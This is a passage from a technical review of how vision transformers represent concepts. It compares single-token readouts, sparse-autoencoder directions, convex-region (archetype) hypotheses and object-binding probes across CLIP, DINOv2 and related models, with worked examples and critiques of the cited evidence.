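$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{x}^* + \alpha\,(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}^*), \qquad \alpha = 100$$

and hold the outputs of all later heads and MLPs at their values from the noise run, so that only the chosen head's direct contribution reaches the end. The decoder draws the result.

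Takatsuki and colleagues tested the pictures by ablating heads. Ablating heads whose pictures looked more like the input tended to change the final vector more, though some of these heads had little effect, perhaps because other heads compensated. In a second test, they pasted an object such as a flower onto a photograph and used another model to pick out the heads whose pictures showed the flower. Removing those heads moved CLIP's output back towards its output for the original photograph. This worked better than removing random heads from the same layers, and almost as well as a search that chose heads directly by their effect on the output.

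This is stronger support than most word-based readouts have, since the pictures predicted what an intervention would do. But like nearest-text retrieval, a diffusion decoder always returns something, and what it draws depends on the images it learned from. Takatsuki and colleagues warn that the decoder can introduce artefacts and that such strong amplification may alter the content. They used eight ImageNet photographs and looked at what the heads and MLPs contribute to the final output. They leave visualising patch tokens to future work, so the method has not yet produced a picture of what a single patch token holds.

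## The view that concepts are directions shared by all tokens

In the second view, a token's hidden state is a sum of concepts. The token over the car's front wheel might contain a lot of "round", some "metal" and a trace of "bottom row of the picture". Each of these concepts is a direction in the space of hidden states, and any token in any image can contain it. A single name for the token describes the whole sum but doesn't show which concepts are in it.

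### From a name to a sum

The assumption behind this view is the linear representation hypothesis. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write it, up to a constant, as

$$\mathbf{z} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{m} u_k\,\mathbf{d}_k$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ is a hidden state with $D$ coordinates, each $\mathbf{d}_k$ is a vector of length 1 whose direction stands for a concept, and $u_k$ is the amount of that concept in the token. They add three conditions. There are many more directions than coordinates ($m \gg D$), any two directions are nearly at right angles ($|\mathbf{d}_k \cdot \mathbf{d}_l| \le \delta$ for some small $\delta$), and only a few of the amounts $u_k$ differ from zero in any one token.

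Superposition is the idea that a network represents more features than it has coordinates. If the network stores these features along directions that don't line up with its coordinates, each coordinate picks up a little of many features. This would explain why single coordinates, or neurons, are so hard to interpret. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron in CLIP that responds to objects as different as mobile phones and rulers.

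A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at exact right angles, but for very many more if they may overlap slightly. The price is interference. Suppose a later layer measures the amount of concept $k$ by taking a dot product:

$$\mathbf{d}_k \cdot \mathbf{z} = u_k + \sum_{l \ne k} u_l\,(\mathbf{d}_k \cdot \mathbf{d}_l)$$

The first term is the correct amount, and the other terms are error. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{768} = 0.036$. If a token contains 20 concepts, each with an amount of 1, the other 19 add a typical error of $0.036 \times \sqrt{19} = 0.16$. With 500 concepts, the error is about 0.81, nearly as large as the amount being measured. A trained network's directions are not random, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show why superposition depends on sparsity.

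The amounts form a table with a row for each token and a column for each direction. Each row lists all the concepts in one token, whereas the single-token view replaces that list with one word. Each column shows where one concept appears, across the patches of an image and across images.

The hypothesis claims that such a sum exists and that its directions match concepts people recognise. Chiaburu and colleagues stress that the three conditions concern only the first claim. A dictionary could satisfy all three without any of its directions matching a concept people recognise.

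### How a sparse autoencoder learns the directions

Nobody knows the directions in advance, so researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder to find them. It is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a short list of amounts and then rebuilds the hidden state from that list. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, use the basic version. Its encoder and decoder are

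$$\mathbf{u} = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{z} - \mathbf{b})\right), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{z}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{b}$$

and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{z} - \hat{\mathbf{z}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{u}\|_1$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a learned offset. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary atoms, which serve as the directions $\mathbf{d}_k$, and the vector $\mathbf{u}$ is the token's code. The first term of the loss penalises inaccurate copies. The second is the sum of the amounts in the code, and minimising it pushes most of them to zero.

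The researcher supplies no labels but does choose $\lambda$, which strongly affects how many atoms each copy uses. Lim and colleagues tried three values on class tokens from CLIP ViT-L/14, with a dictionary of 65,536 atoms. With $\lambda = 0$ the copies were almost perfect, but each used about 17,571 atoms. At $\lambda = 0.00008$ the average fell to 29 atoms, and at ten times that value to fewer than 6, while the mean squared error rose from 0.0026 to 0.0069. The number of concepts a sparse autoencoder finds in a token therefore depends on how accurate the copy has to be. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest amounts, which fixes the number directly.

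The atoms come without names. People supply those afterwards, by looking at the images or patches on which an atom is most active.

### One token with two codes

A small example shows how the code works and what it leaves open. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, the offset is zero, and the dictionary has three atoms:

- metal: $(1, 0)$
- round: $(0, 1)$
- wheel: $(0.6, 0.8)$

Let the encoder's rows for these atoms be $(1, -0.75)$, $(-1, 0.75)$ and $(0, 1.25)$, and take the token $\mathbf{z} = (2, 2)$. Multiplying gives $0.5$, $-0.5$ and $2.5$. ReLU removes the negative number, so the code is $\mathbf{u} = (0.5, 0, 2.5)$. The decoder then computes

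$$0.5\,(1, 0) + 2.5\,(0.6, 0.8) = (2, 2)$$

which is a perfect copy. An analyst would describe this token as mostly wheel, with a little extra metal.

But the code $(2, 2, 0)$ gives $2\,(1,0) + 2\,(0,1) = (2,2)$ as well. Now the token contains metal and round in equal amounts and no wheel. In fact every code of the form

$$(2 - 0.6t,\;\; 2 - 0.8t,\;\; t), \qquad 0 \le t \le 2.5$$

rebuilds the token exactly. The two codes above are the ends of this range, and each uses two atoms, so a rule that allows two atoms per token cannot choose between them. The penalty in the loss can, because the amounts add up to 3 in the wheel code and 4 in the other. It would prefer the wheel code even if the network had computed "metal" and "round" separately and had no use for "wheel".

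Real dictionaries leave much more freedom. With 49,152 atoms in 768 dimensions, requiring an exact copy leaves at least 48,384 of the numbers in the code undetermined. Only the requirements that the code be sparse and contain no negative numbers narrow the choice. This freedom is why there is a worry that different training runs may settle on different atoms.

### Training on patches or on the class token

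Many vision autoencoders are trained only on the class token or another summary of the whole image. They can show that an image contains a hen, but not where it is, and they don't need atoms for the content of individual patches, such as gravel. Lim and colleagues trained their autoencoder, PatchSAE, on all 197 tokens that CLIP ViT-B/16 produces from an image, taken after the eleventh of its twelve blocks. PatchSAE therefore uses the same 49,152 atoms for the class token and every patch.

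Training on all tokens makes it possible to map where each atom is active in an image. Lim and colleagues arrange an atom's activations on the 196 patches in a 14 by 14 grid and lay it over the image as a soft mask. In two images of hens in different settings, one atom was active on the relevant regions of both, while atoms for "yellow" and "net" were active in only one. On a patch showing a dog's nose, the active atoms include one whose most typical images also show dogs' noses.

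To describe a whole image, they count the patches on which an atom exceeds a threshold of 0.2. Chiaburu and colleagues, who also train on patches, instead use the atom's largest value on any patch. Counting makes concepts that cover a large area, such as sky, look more important, whereas with the maximum a small object, such as a number plate, can score as high as the sky.

Training on all tokens also makes the codes longer. With the same settings, an autoencoder trained on all tokens used 149 atoms per token, compared with about 25 for one trained only on class tokens. Patch tokens vary more than class tokens, and their codes have to represent local texture and position as well as objects.

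### What the atoms respond to at each layer

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues compiled the largest catalogue of atoms in vision transformers. They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer they studied in a supervised classifier, CLIP and DINOv2, and kept only autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance. They then annotated 200 atoms per layer by hand, about 6,600 in total, and checked one another's descriptions.

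First they tested whether the atoms were easier to interpret than the model's own neurons. For each layer they mixed 640 visualisations of atoms and neurons, hid which was which, and rated each one as interpretable (1), maybe (0.5) or not (0). Sixteen people from outside the field did a similar rating. Both groups found the atoms significantly more interpretable at every layer. The middle layers scored lower than the early and late ones, and some of their atoms responded to things that are hard to describe, such as the narrow space between two objects or a vanishing point.

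The visualisations showed both the whole image and the patch with the strongest response. An atom from an early layer that responds to a certain edge looks meaningless in full photographs, because the edge may belong to a roof in one and a shoe in another. Kim and colleagues found such atoms consistently interpretable when they looked at the patches.

The annotations show a gradual change with depth. Colours and lines dominate the early layers, and objects and their parts become common later. An atom in layer 5 (counting from 0), for example, responds to the foreheads of many different animals. Two groups of early atoms are especially well documented:

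- **Curve detectors.** Kim and colleagues measured how the response of certain atoms in the second layer changed with the angle of a curve. Each atom preferred one angle, and together they covered the full circle.
- **Position detectors.** Some early atoms respond to a particular row, column or patch of the grid, whatever the picture shows. Deeper in the network their maps become more diffuse, but together they still cover the whole grid.

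Position detectors are a problem for the view that each token holds one nameable concept. The token for a patch of green leaves in the third row holds both "third row" and "green", and neither is the token's single meaning. A readout that compares tokens with a list of nouns and adjectives would miss the position, since no word on the list means "third row".

The catalogue is limited because two hundred atoms are a small sample of a layer's dictionary, the researchers annotated the atoms themselves, and a description based on an atom's strongest responses may not fit its weaker ones. To link the atoms into circuits, Kim and colleagues averaged each atom over all tokens, reasoning that many tokens encode similar features. This redundancy would be expected if concepts are shared directions.

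In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) found a similar progression without an autoencoder. They used CLIP-Dissect to label 768 neurons in each of the 12 blocks of four models: a supervised classifier, DINOv2, CLIP and MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. CLIP-Dissect finds which of 113,305 images activate a neuron most, then uses CLIP to choose the word that best fits those images from 20,000 common English words. They kept only neurons whose match was better than the average for their layer, about 310 to 330 per layer.

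Colours were the main category in the first layer of all four models and had almost disappeared by the last, while objects and living things grew from a small share to the largest. Early layers had fewer than 100 different labels, and 19 neurons in the supervised model shared the label "green". The number of different labels roughly doubled in later layers. Training also affected the labels. In late layers of CLIP, about a quarter of the labelled neurons had names of activities, which Dorszewski and colleagues connect with the captions CLIP was trained on.

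The doubling is weaker evidence than the shift from colours to objects. After filtering, the labels in use included only 45 colours and 74 textures and materials, but 449 objects and machines. A layer that mostly encodes colours could therefore hardly have 200 different labels, however finely it distinguished shades. A similar number of neurons passed the filter in every layer, and Dorszewski and colleagues argue from this that the early labels are no less reliable. But a filter set at each layer's own average will pass a similar share almost regardless of how good the labels are. The shift is better supported because Kim and colleagues also found it, using different units and human annotators.

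Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, add that models with different training objectives learn different semantic abstractions. They also argue that looking at typical images only produces a hypothesis about an atom, which researchers then have to test with a controlled intervention on the same atom.

### Whether an atom stands for one thing

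If a direction stands for a single concept, the images that activate it should resemble one another. Pach and colleagues turned this into a monosemanticity score. The calculation for one atom has four steps:

1. Pass a large set of images through a separate image encoder, usually DINOv2, and compute the cosine similarity $s_{nm}$ of every pair of images.
2. Record the atom's activation on each image and rescale the activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, giving $\tilde{a}_n$.
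3. Give each pair the weight $\tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m$, which is large only if both images activate the atom strongly.
4. Take the weighted average of the similarities:

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \ne m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \ne m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m}$$

(The formula in the paper divides by the number of pairs, but Pach and colleagues describe a weighted average, and their scores of up to 1.00 are possible only with the weights in the denominator.)

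To check the score against human judgement, they showed people two grids of 16 images, each grid containing the strongest images for one unit, and asked which set looked more similar and more focused on the same thing. The study covered 1,000 pairs of units and 71 participants, with three answers per pair and a majority vote. People agreed with the score in 79.0% of cases. Agreement was 55.7%, little better than a coin toss, when the scores differed by less than 0.1, and rose to 93.5% when they differed by more than 0.8. (A table in the appendix gives 100% for those widest gaps.)

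Pach and colleagues then scored autoencoders trained on class tokens from CLIP ViT-L. In every layer they tested, the best of the model's own neurons scored 0.01, while the best atom scored at least 0.57 in a dictionary the same size as the layer and 1.00 in one 64 times as large. These are the best cases, though, and a larger dictionary is more likely to contain an atom that is active on only a few near-identical photographs. The average atom scored much lower. For the final layer and the better of two autoencoder types, the average was 0.16 at the original size, peaked at 0.23 with four times as many atoms, and fell to 0.13 with 64 times as many.

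The comparison with neurons probably also exaggerates the difference. Imagine five images, two of parrots with a similarity of 0.9, and three others that resemble nothing. An atom with activations $(1, 1, 0, 0, 0)$ gives weight only to the parrots and scores 0.9. A neuron with activations $(1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0)$ has the same two favourite images, but the weights now add up to 3.25 over the ten pairs, so it scores $0.9/3.25 = 0.28$. A neuron's values usually spread around an average, and after rescaling, most images end up somewhere in the middle and count towards the score. Its low score may thus partly reflect that it is never silent, and not only that its strongest images are a jumble. (With CLIP in place of DINOv2 as the judge of similarity, neurons averaged 0.48 and atoms about 0.6.)

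Sparsity raises the score but makes the copy worse. Here $K$ is the number of atoms that training allows per token, averaged over a batch:

| $K$ | Average score | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 31.3% |
| 10 | 0.19 | 60.6% |
| 20 | 0.16 | 66.8% |
| 50 | 0.07 | 74.9% |

The atoms that look most like single concepts come from dictionaries that leave out most of what the token contains. The human study supports the score as a measure of how similar the images look, which is narrower than interpretability. Chiaburu and colleagues found that the usual measures of interpretability do not correlate with one another.

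### How many atoms a patch needs

Sparse autoencoders came to vision from language models, where they need fewer active atoms. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) present *Prisma*, an open-source toolkit with more than 80 trained autoencoders. They report over 500 active atoms per patch in CLIP ViT-B/32, compared with 12 to 74 per token in GPT-2 Small, a language model, at a comparable level of explained variance. When they allowed only 64 or 128 atoms per token in CLIP, the atoms still responded to several unrelated things.

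They suggest four possible reasons. Images may contain more information than text. A patch may also be a larger unit than a word. GPT-2 has about 1,024 tokens and ViT-B/32 about 50, a ratio of about 20, and dividing 500 by 20 gives 25, well within the range for language. The class token and the patch tokens have different statistics, so one setting may not suit both. Finally, researchers have borrowed their training methods from work on language, and methods designed for images might find sparser codes.

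The 149 atoms that Lim and colleagues needed in ViT-B/16 give some support to the explanation from patch size, because that model's patches have a quarter of the area and four times 149 is about 600. But the match may be a coincidence, since the two autoencoders also differ in their training and perhaps in the accuracy of their copies. Dividing by 20 also assumes that a whole photograph contains as much information as a text of 1,024 tokens, which nobody has shown.

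Joseph and colleagues also compared how much of the dictionary each kind of token uses. The share of atoms that are ever active grows in deeper layers for the class token and shrinks for patch tokens. They interpret this as information moving from the patches into the class token. They also found that replacing the hidden state with its copy can change the model's output. With some autoencoders for the class token, especially in late layers, the replacement lowered the model's loss, and they suspect this is because the copy removes noise.

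Five hundred atoms are only about 1% of the dictionary's 49,152, so the code is sparse by comparison, but it is still far too long for a person to read as a description of one patch. In practice, researchers look only at the few strongest atoms, which restores some of the selectivity of a single name.

### The same atoms after adaptation

Shared directions let researchers compare two versions of a model concept by concept. Lim and colleagues compared CLIP before and after adaptation with MaPLe, which keeps CLIP's weights fixed and adds a few trainable tokens to its image and text networks. They wanted to know whether the adapted model recognises new concepts or makes better use of old ones.

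They first checked that the atoms contain the information CLIP uses. When the copy replaced the original hidden states, accuracy on ImageNet was 64.82%, compared with 68.25% for the unaltered model. With all atoms switched off, it fell to 0.1%. Switching off the atoms most often active for a class greatly reduced accuracy, while switching off the same number of random atoms made little difference.

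Next they found the most active atoms for each class, before and after adaptation, on 11 datasets. The table gives the average number of atoms per class for four of these datasets, using the classes that MaPLe was trained on.

| Dataset | Accuracy before and after | Highly active both times | Only before | Only after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 92.57%, 97.49% | 11.25 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
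| Flowers102 | 56.32%, 88.07% | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| DTD (textures) | 53.12%, 75.17% | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 42.61%, 73.07% | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 |

On flowers, accuracy rose by more than 30 percentage points while the leading atoms stayed practically the same. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly connects existing concepts to the right classes. The clear exception is EuroSAT, where about four new atoms per class became highly active. In the class the researchers examined closely, these new atoms were relevant.

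The conclusion fits the data, but the experimental set-up may partly explain it. The autoencoder was trained on the original CLIP, so it could describe the adapted model only in terms of old atoms. Any new direction created by adaptation would be reconstructed poorly or appear as a mixture of those atoms. Lim and colleagues partly addressed this by training a second autoencoder on a version of CLIP that MaPLe had adapted to ImageNet, and the switching-off test gave consistent results. MaPLe also changes the text side, which moves the vectors that represent the classes, so one would expect much of the improvement to come from new connections. Methods that change the image network's own weights may behave differently. Dorszewski and colleagues fine-tuned models on bird species and on blood cells, and found that this generally reduced the number of concepts and shifted the remaining ones towards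 the task.

### What a single name leaves out

The direction view is consistent with much of the single-token view. An atom can be active on some patches and inactive on others, and the patches where it is active often coincide with an object. For many patches, the strongest atom has an obvious name, which may well match the one a readout such as the logit lens would give.

It can even explain where such names come from. CLIP scores a text $t$ by a dot product with its vector $T(t)$, after a linear projection $P$. If the token is a sum of atoms, and one ignores the offset and the copying error, so is its score:

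$$\langle P\mathbf{z},\, T(t) \rangle \approx \sum_k u_k\, \langle P\mathbf{d}_k,\, T(t) \rangle$$

Each active atom raises or lowers a text's score in proportion to the atom's amount, and the token gets the name with the highest total. In the example with two coordinates, suppose the text vector for "wheel" is $(0.6, 0.8)$. The code with metal and round gives "wheel" a score of $2 \times 0.6 + 2 \times 0.8 = 2.8$. The code with a wheel atom gives $0.5 \times 0.6 + 2.5 \times 1 = 2.8$. The token is named "wheel" either way, so the name cannot show whether the token contains a concept of a wheel or only the properties that wheels have.

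On the direction view, a token contains more than its name describes. Two patches may share the name "hen" while one also contains "yellow" and the other "net", and a later layer could respond to either difference. A concept can also appear in more than one kind of patch. Lim and colleagues found atoms that respond both to a thing and to the written word for it, such as a cupcake atom that is active on cakes and on lettering. A list with one name per token would label these patches "cake" and "text" and would not show what they share.

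This view can overlook how an object's parts are arranged. A standard autoencoder encodes each token separately, and the counts of Lim and colleagues and the averages of Kim and colleagues discard the positions of the patches. A car with its wheels below the body could therefore produce the same counts and averages as a pile of car parts. Some newer autoencoders do take a token's position or neighbours into account.

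## The view that concepts lie in regions or between tokens

In both the single-token view and the direction view, each concept is located inside one token at a time. On the direction view, a token can also contain any amount of a concept, because a direction extends without limit. Some researchers now propose that a concept is a bounded region of the space, close to a landmark such as a typical rabbit. Others study facts that no single token can represent, such as whether two patches show the same dog.

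### Blends of landmarks

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, started from the view that concepts are directions. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the tokens of a DINOv2 Base model, with 32,000 learned directions, called atoms, and about eight allowed per token. Its reconstructions explained more than 88% of the variance. They checked whether the atoms were nearly at right angles, as the linear representation hypothesis requires. The atoms began as random directions, and training made them more alike. Some pairs pointed in almost opposite directions, such as one atom for white shirts and one for black. Three atoms were active across the whole dataset and encoded whether a token lay on the left, on the right or at the bottom.

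These results do not refute the direction view. An autoencoder that allows no negative amounts needs a separate atom for each end of an axis, so opposite pairs are expected. Fel and colleagues also point out that hidden states vary more along some directions than others, which would draw more atoms along those directions. To reduce instability, they require every atom to be a mixture of real hidden states, which probably also pulls the atoms closer together.

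Fel and colleagues then looked at the patch tokens without an autoencoder. Within one image, a few principal components (the directions along which the tokens vary most) captured much of the variation. Colouring each patch by the first three gave smooth maps that followed the outlines of objects. Position embeddings do not seem to explain this smoothness, because the maps stayed smooth after the position information was removed. Linear decoders could recover a token's exact position only up to layer 8, and by the final layers position took up only a two-dimensional plane. Fel and colleagues suggest that tokens shift gradually between a limited number of landmarks, which they call archetypes.

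They named the resulting proposal the Minkowski representation hypothesis. It describes a token as a sum of several blends. One blend might place the token among animals (mostly rabbit, a little cat), another among colours and a third among textures:

$$\mathbf{z} = \sum_{t \in S}\; \sum_{j \in T_t} w_{j}\,\mathbf{a}_j, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j \in T_t} w_j = 1 \;\text{ for each } t \in S$$

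The vectors $\mathbf{a}_j$ are the landmarks, each $T_t$ is a group of them such as the animals, and $S$ contains the few groups that this token uses. This resembles the sum of atoms in the direction view, except that the weights within each group must add up to 1. A token therefore cannot contain twice as much "rabbit" as the rabbit landmark, and it can become more like a rabbit only by becoming less like the other animals. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors had described human concepts in a similar way, as convex regions, meaning that if two objects fall under a concept, so does everything on the straight line between them.

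### From attention to a sum of shapes

The main theoretical argument for the hypothesis comes from the attention layer. Because a head's softmax weights are positive and add up to 1, the head adds to each token a weighted average of vectors, one from each token in the image. The set of all weighted averages of some points is their convex hull, which is a line segment for two points and a triangle for three.

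The heads' outputs then add up. If one vector can lie anywhere in a shape $P$ and another anywhere in a shape $Q$, their sum can lie anywhere in the Minkowski sum of the two shapes:

$$P \oplus Q = \{\,\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{q} : \mathbf{p} \in P,\; \mathbf{q} \in Q\,\}$$

So the output of the attention layer lies in the Minkowski sum of the heads' convex hulls.

In a two-dimensional example with two heads, the first head blends three animals, with landmarks at cat $(0,0)$, fox $(2,0)$ and rabbit $(0,2)$, so its outputs fill a triangle. The second blends two positions, left $(0,0)$ and right $(4,2)$, so its outputs fill a line segment. The Minkowski sum is the area the triangle sweeps out as it slides along the segment without turning. This area is a pentagon with corners at $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$, $(6,2)$, $(4,4)$ and $(0,2)$. A token that is half cat and half rabbit, midway between left and right,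 lies at $(0,1) + (2,1) = (2,2)$.

However, a token that is two-thirds rabbit and one-third fox, and a third of the way from left to right, also lies at $(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{4}{3}) + (\tfrac{4}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}) = (2,2)$. The two codes for one wheel token raised the same difficulty. A 768-dimensional space has more room to keep the blends apart, but the definition does not require them to be separate.

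The derivation is correct, but it applies to any transformer with softmax attention, even one with random weights, so it cannot show that the corners correspond to concepts such as "rabbit". In attention, the corners come from the current image's tokens, so they change with each image, whereas the hypothesis has a single set of landmarks for the whole layer. Every head also contributes to every token, while the hypothesis allows only a few active groups. Hidden states also include MLP outputs. Fel and colleagues prove that linear maps and fixed offsets preserve the structure of a blend, but this proof does not cover MLPs, which are nonlinear.

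Fel and colleagues also suggest that DINOv2's training might encourage an arrangement of tokens around landmarks, because the student learns to match the teacher's token scores over 128,000 learned prototypes. This explanation wouldn't apply to CLIP or to a supervised classifier.

### How far the evidence for regions goes

Fel and colleagues call their empirical results "compatible evidence, not proof". In one test on tokens from the last layer of DINOv2 Base, a straight line from one token to another soon left the part of the space where real tokens lie, while a path through neighbouring tokens stayed close to the data. They take this as a sign that tokens move by shifting weights within each head's hull.

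But a path made of hops between real tokens can hardly move far from them. The straight lines are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because a sum of convex shapes is convex and so contains every straight line between two of its points. The result fits the hypothesis only if different tokens use different groups of landmarks, which the hypothesis allows, or if real tokens fill only part of the shape. A curved surface with no landmarks would produce the same result.

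The other test used archetypal analysis, which rebuilds every token as a weighted average of a few landmarks that are themselves averages of observed tokens. Despite this constraint, it matched the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction with only ten landmarks per image. But the landmarks are specific to each image, while the autoencoder has to use one dictionary for all images. The tokens of one image vary along only a few directions, so ten well-chosen points might be enough whatever the true geometry. The test also rebuilds each token from a single weighted average, so it does not test whether tokens are sums of several such averages.

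The region and direction views make different predictions about editing. If "rabbit" is a direction, adding more of it should keep making a token more rabbit-like. If "rabbit" is a landmark, the resemblance should peak near the landmark and then decline as the token moves past it.

### Two dogs in one picture

Suppose a photograph shows two dogs lying side by side. One patch covers the first dog's ear, another covers the first dog's back, and a third covers the second dog's back. A "dog" atom could be active on all three patches, and a readout could label all three "dog", but neither would show that the first two patches belong to one dog and the third to the other.

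Cognitive scientists call the ability to group an object's parts "object binding". Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, argue that grouping patches into objects has to be a relation between tokens, because each token starts from a single patch. They call this relation IsSameObject. A token could carry a tag such as "first dog", but the tag would be meaningful only when compared with the tags on other tokens.

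A vision transformer needs position embeddings to distinguish exact copies of an object, such as two copies of the same dog. Without these embeddings, two patches with the same pixels have identical queries, keys and values, so attention and the MLP give them identical outputs.

To read the relation from a pair of tokens $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$, Li and colleagues compared several probes. The linear probe gives each token a score and adds the two. The quadratic probe instead compares the tokens through a product:

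$$\text{IsSameObject}(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y}) = \sigma\!\left(\mathbf{x}^{\top} W_1^{\top} W_2\, \mathbf{y} + b\right)$$

where $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. The matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ project the tokens into a smaller space, much as attention computes queries and keys, and the probe takes the dot product there. A simpler "diagonal" version multiplies only matching coordinates. Pointwise probes first classify each token by itself, either by object class or by which object in the image it belongs to, and then compare the two classifications.

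The full quadratic probe did best from the middle layers of DINOv2-Large onwards. It beat the linear probe partly because the linear probe can only add the two tokens' contributions, while the quadratic probe can multiply them. Suppose the first dog's tokens carry the tag $+1$ and the second dog's $-1$. Adding tags gives $2$ and $-2$ for the two same-dog pairs and $0$ for a mixed pair, so no threshold can accept both same-dog pairs and reject the mixed one. Multiplying gives $1$, $1$ and $-1$, which a threshold can separate. The quadratic probe's advantage over the object-class probe is more informative, because it suggests that the tokens distinguish objects of the same class.

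Li and colleagues trained the probes on pairs of patches from ADE20K, a set of photographs with outlined objects. Always answering "different" would be correct for 72.6% of pairs.

| Model | Best accuracy | Depth of the best layer (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 1.00 |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5% | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8% | 0.77 |
| Supervised ViT-L | 84.2% | 0.39 |
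| CLIP ViT-L | 82.9% | 0.65 |
| MAE ViT-L | 76.3% | 0.13 |

The 90.2% accuracy is less impressive because most pairs show different objects. A probe that got every different-object pair right could miss 36% of the same-object pairs and still reach this figure. MAE did worse than a rule with one threshold on the distance between two patch embeddings (77.16%), so the architecture alone does not seem to produce strong binding. The gap between DINOv2 and the other models may be somewhat exaggerated, because DINOv2 processed each 518-pixel image whole. To match its patch grid, Li and colleagues cut the images for CLIP into 224-pixel crops, and patches in different crops could not attend to each other.

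### What happens when the binding signal changes

Li and colleagues treat each hidden state as the sum of a feature part and a binding part, and estimate the binding part with the probe's projection. At layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, they shuffled the binding parts among the patches of an image and retrained a linear segmentation head on the altered hidden states. The mean overlap between predicted and true outlines fell from 35.14% to 28.19% for individual objects and from 44.14% to 39.20% for classes. The part of DINOv2's training loss that they measured rose from 0.618 to 0.675. When they instead gave every patch the average binding part of its true object, the overlap for individual objects rose to 37.02%.

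These results suggest that the projection contains information useful for separating objects. But shuffling any informative part of the hidden states would probably do some damage, and Li and colleagues report no comparison with a random projection of the same size. They acknowledge that they have not shown a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks. In the middle layers, the probe's scores correlated only modestly with the next layer's attention weights (0.16 and 0.20 in the two examples shown).

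The binding part also links the relational view to the view of shared directions. In a test with four identical red cars, Li and colleagues subtracted one car's tokens from the matching tokens of the other three. The differences formed three separate clusters, one per car, along just three principal components. Each token therefore seems to carry a tag along directions that all tokens share, and comparing the tags reveals the relation.

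### Binding fades with distance

Two random patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe can score well by treating nearby patches as parts of the same object. In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Singal (2026) measured how the probe's answer depends on distance. He trained similar probes on DINOv2-Large and its successor, DINOv3-Large, using equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs. He then compared objects of similar size, because larger objects have patches that are farther apart, which could distort the result.

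On the largest objects in DINOv3 (64 patches or more), the average probability of "same object" fell from 0.74 for patches less than three apart to 0.50 for patches 22 to 32 apart. The curves for smaller objects were nearly the same. A simple formula fits the decline:

$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

where $d$ is the distance in patches, $\lambda$ the length scale of the decay and $c$ a floor. On COCO, another set of photographs with outlined objects, DINOv3 gave $\lambda \approx 5.5$ and $c \approx 0.43$. The part above the floor thus halves about every four patches. CLIP showed a similar pattern, with $\lambda \approx 7.6$ and $c \approx 0.42$. In MAE there was almost nothing to measure, since the probe's area under the ROC curve was 0.54, compared with 0.85 for CLIP. (These checks used one layer and one probe per model.) The length scale also depends on the probe and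 on how one groups the distances, so the decline is more reliable than any particular value.

Singal calls the decay alone "close to expected", because neighbouring patches have similar features. He puts more weight on the floor, which he thinks reflects object class. His evidence is that the probe separates two objects of the same class, such as two dogs on a sofa, less reliably than two objects of different classes, such as a dog and the sofa. The difference was 12 to 13 percentage points at each model's best layer, and matching the pairs for distance and object size did not remove it. A classifier based only on the similarity of the two tokens showed a gap of 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3, so raw similarity explains less than half of the effect.

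The floor is less directly linked to class, because he measured it on patches of the same object. To show that distant parts of a dog remain bound, a floor of 0.43 would have to be clearly higher than the probability the probe gives to distant patches of different objects. The floor also varies with depth. In DINOv2 it fell from 0.53 in the earliest layer he tested to nearly zero in the last.

In a picture containing two identical red cars, Li and colleagues found that the middle layers of DINOv2-Large separated the cars and the later layers increasingly merged them, which suggests that grouping by class becomes stronger towards the end. This doesn't fit easily with Singal's finding that confusion between objects of the same class peaked around the middle and was weakest at the end. Singal's figures are better evidence for ordinary images because they come from a large set of photographs,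 whereas exact copies are an unusually hard case. However, he tested only four layers. In both studies, the degree to which the probe confuses "same object" with "same class" depends on the layer.

### Order stored in the background

Relations between objects can depend on even more tokens than relations between their parts. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) showed models pictures of three coloured squares in a row and asked, for example, which colour was to the left of the middle square. They trained linear probes on the squares' visual tokens to predict each square's place in the row. The probes also made consistent predictions on background tokens, predicting the same place throughout a strip around each square's position.

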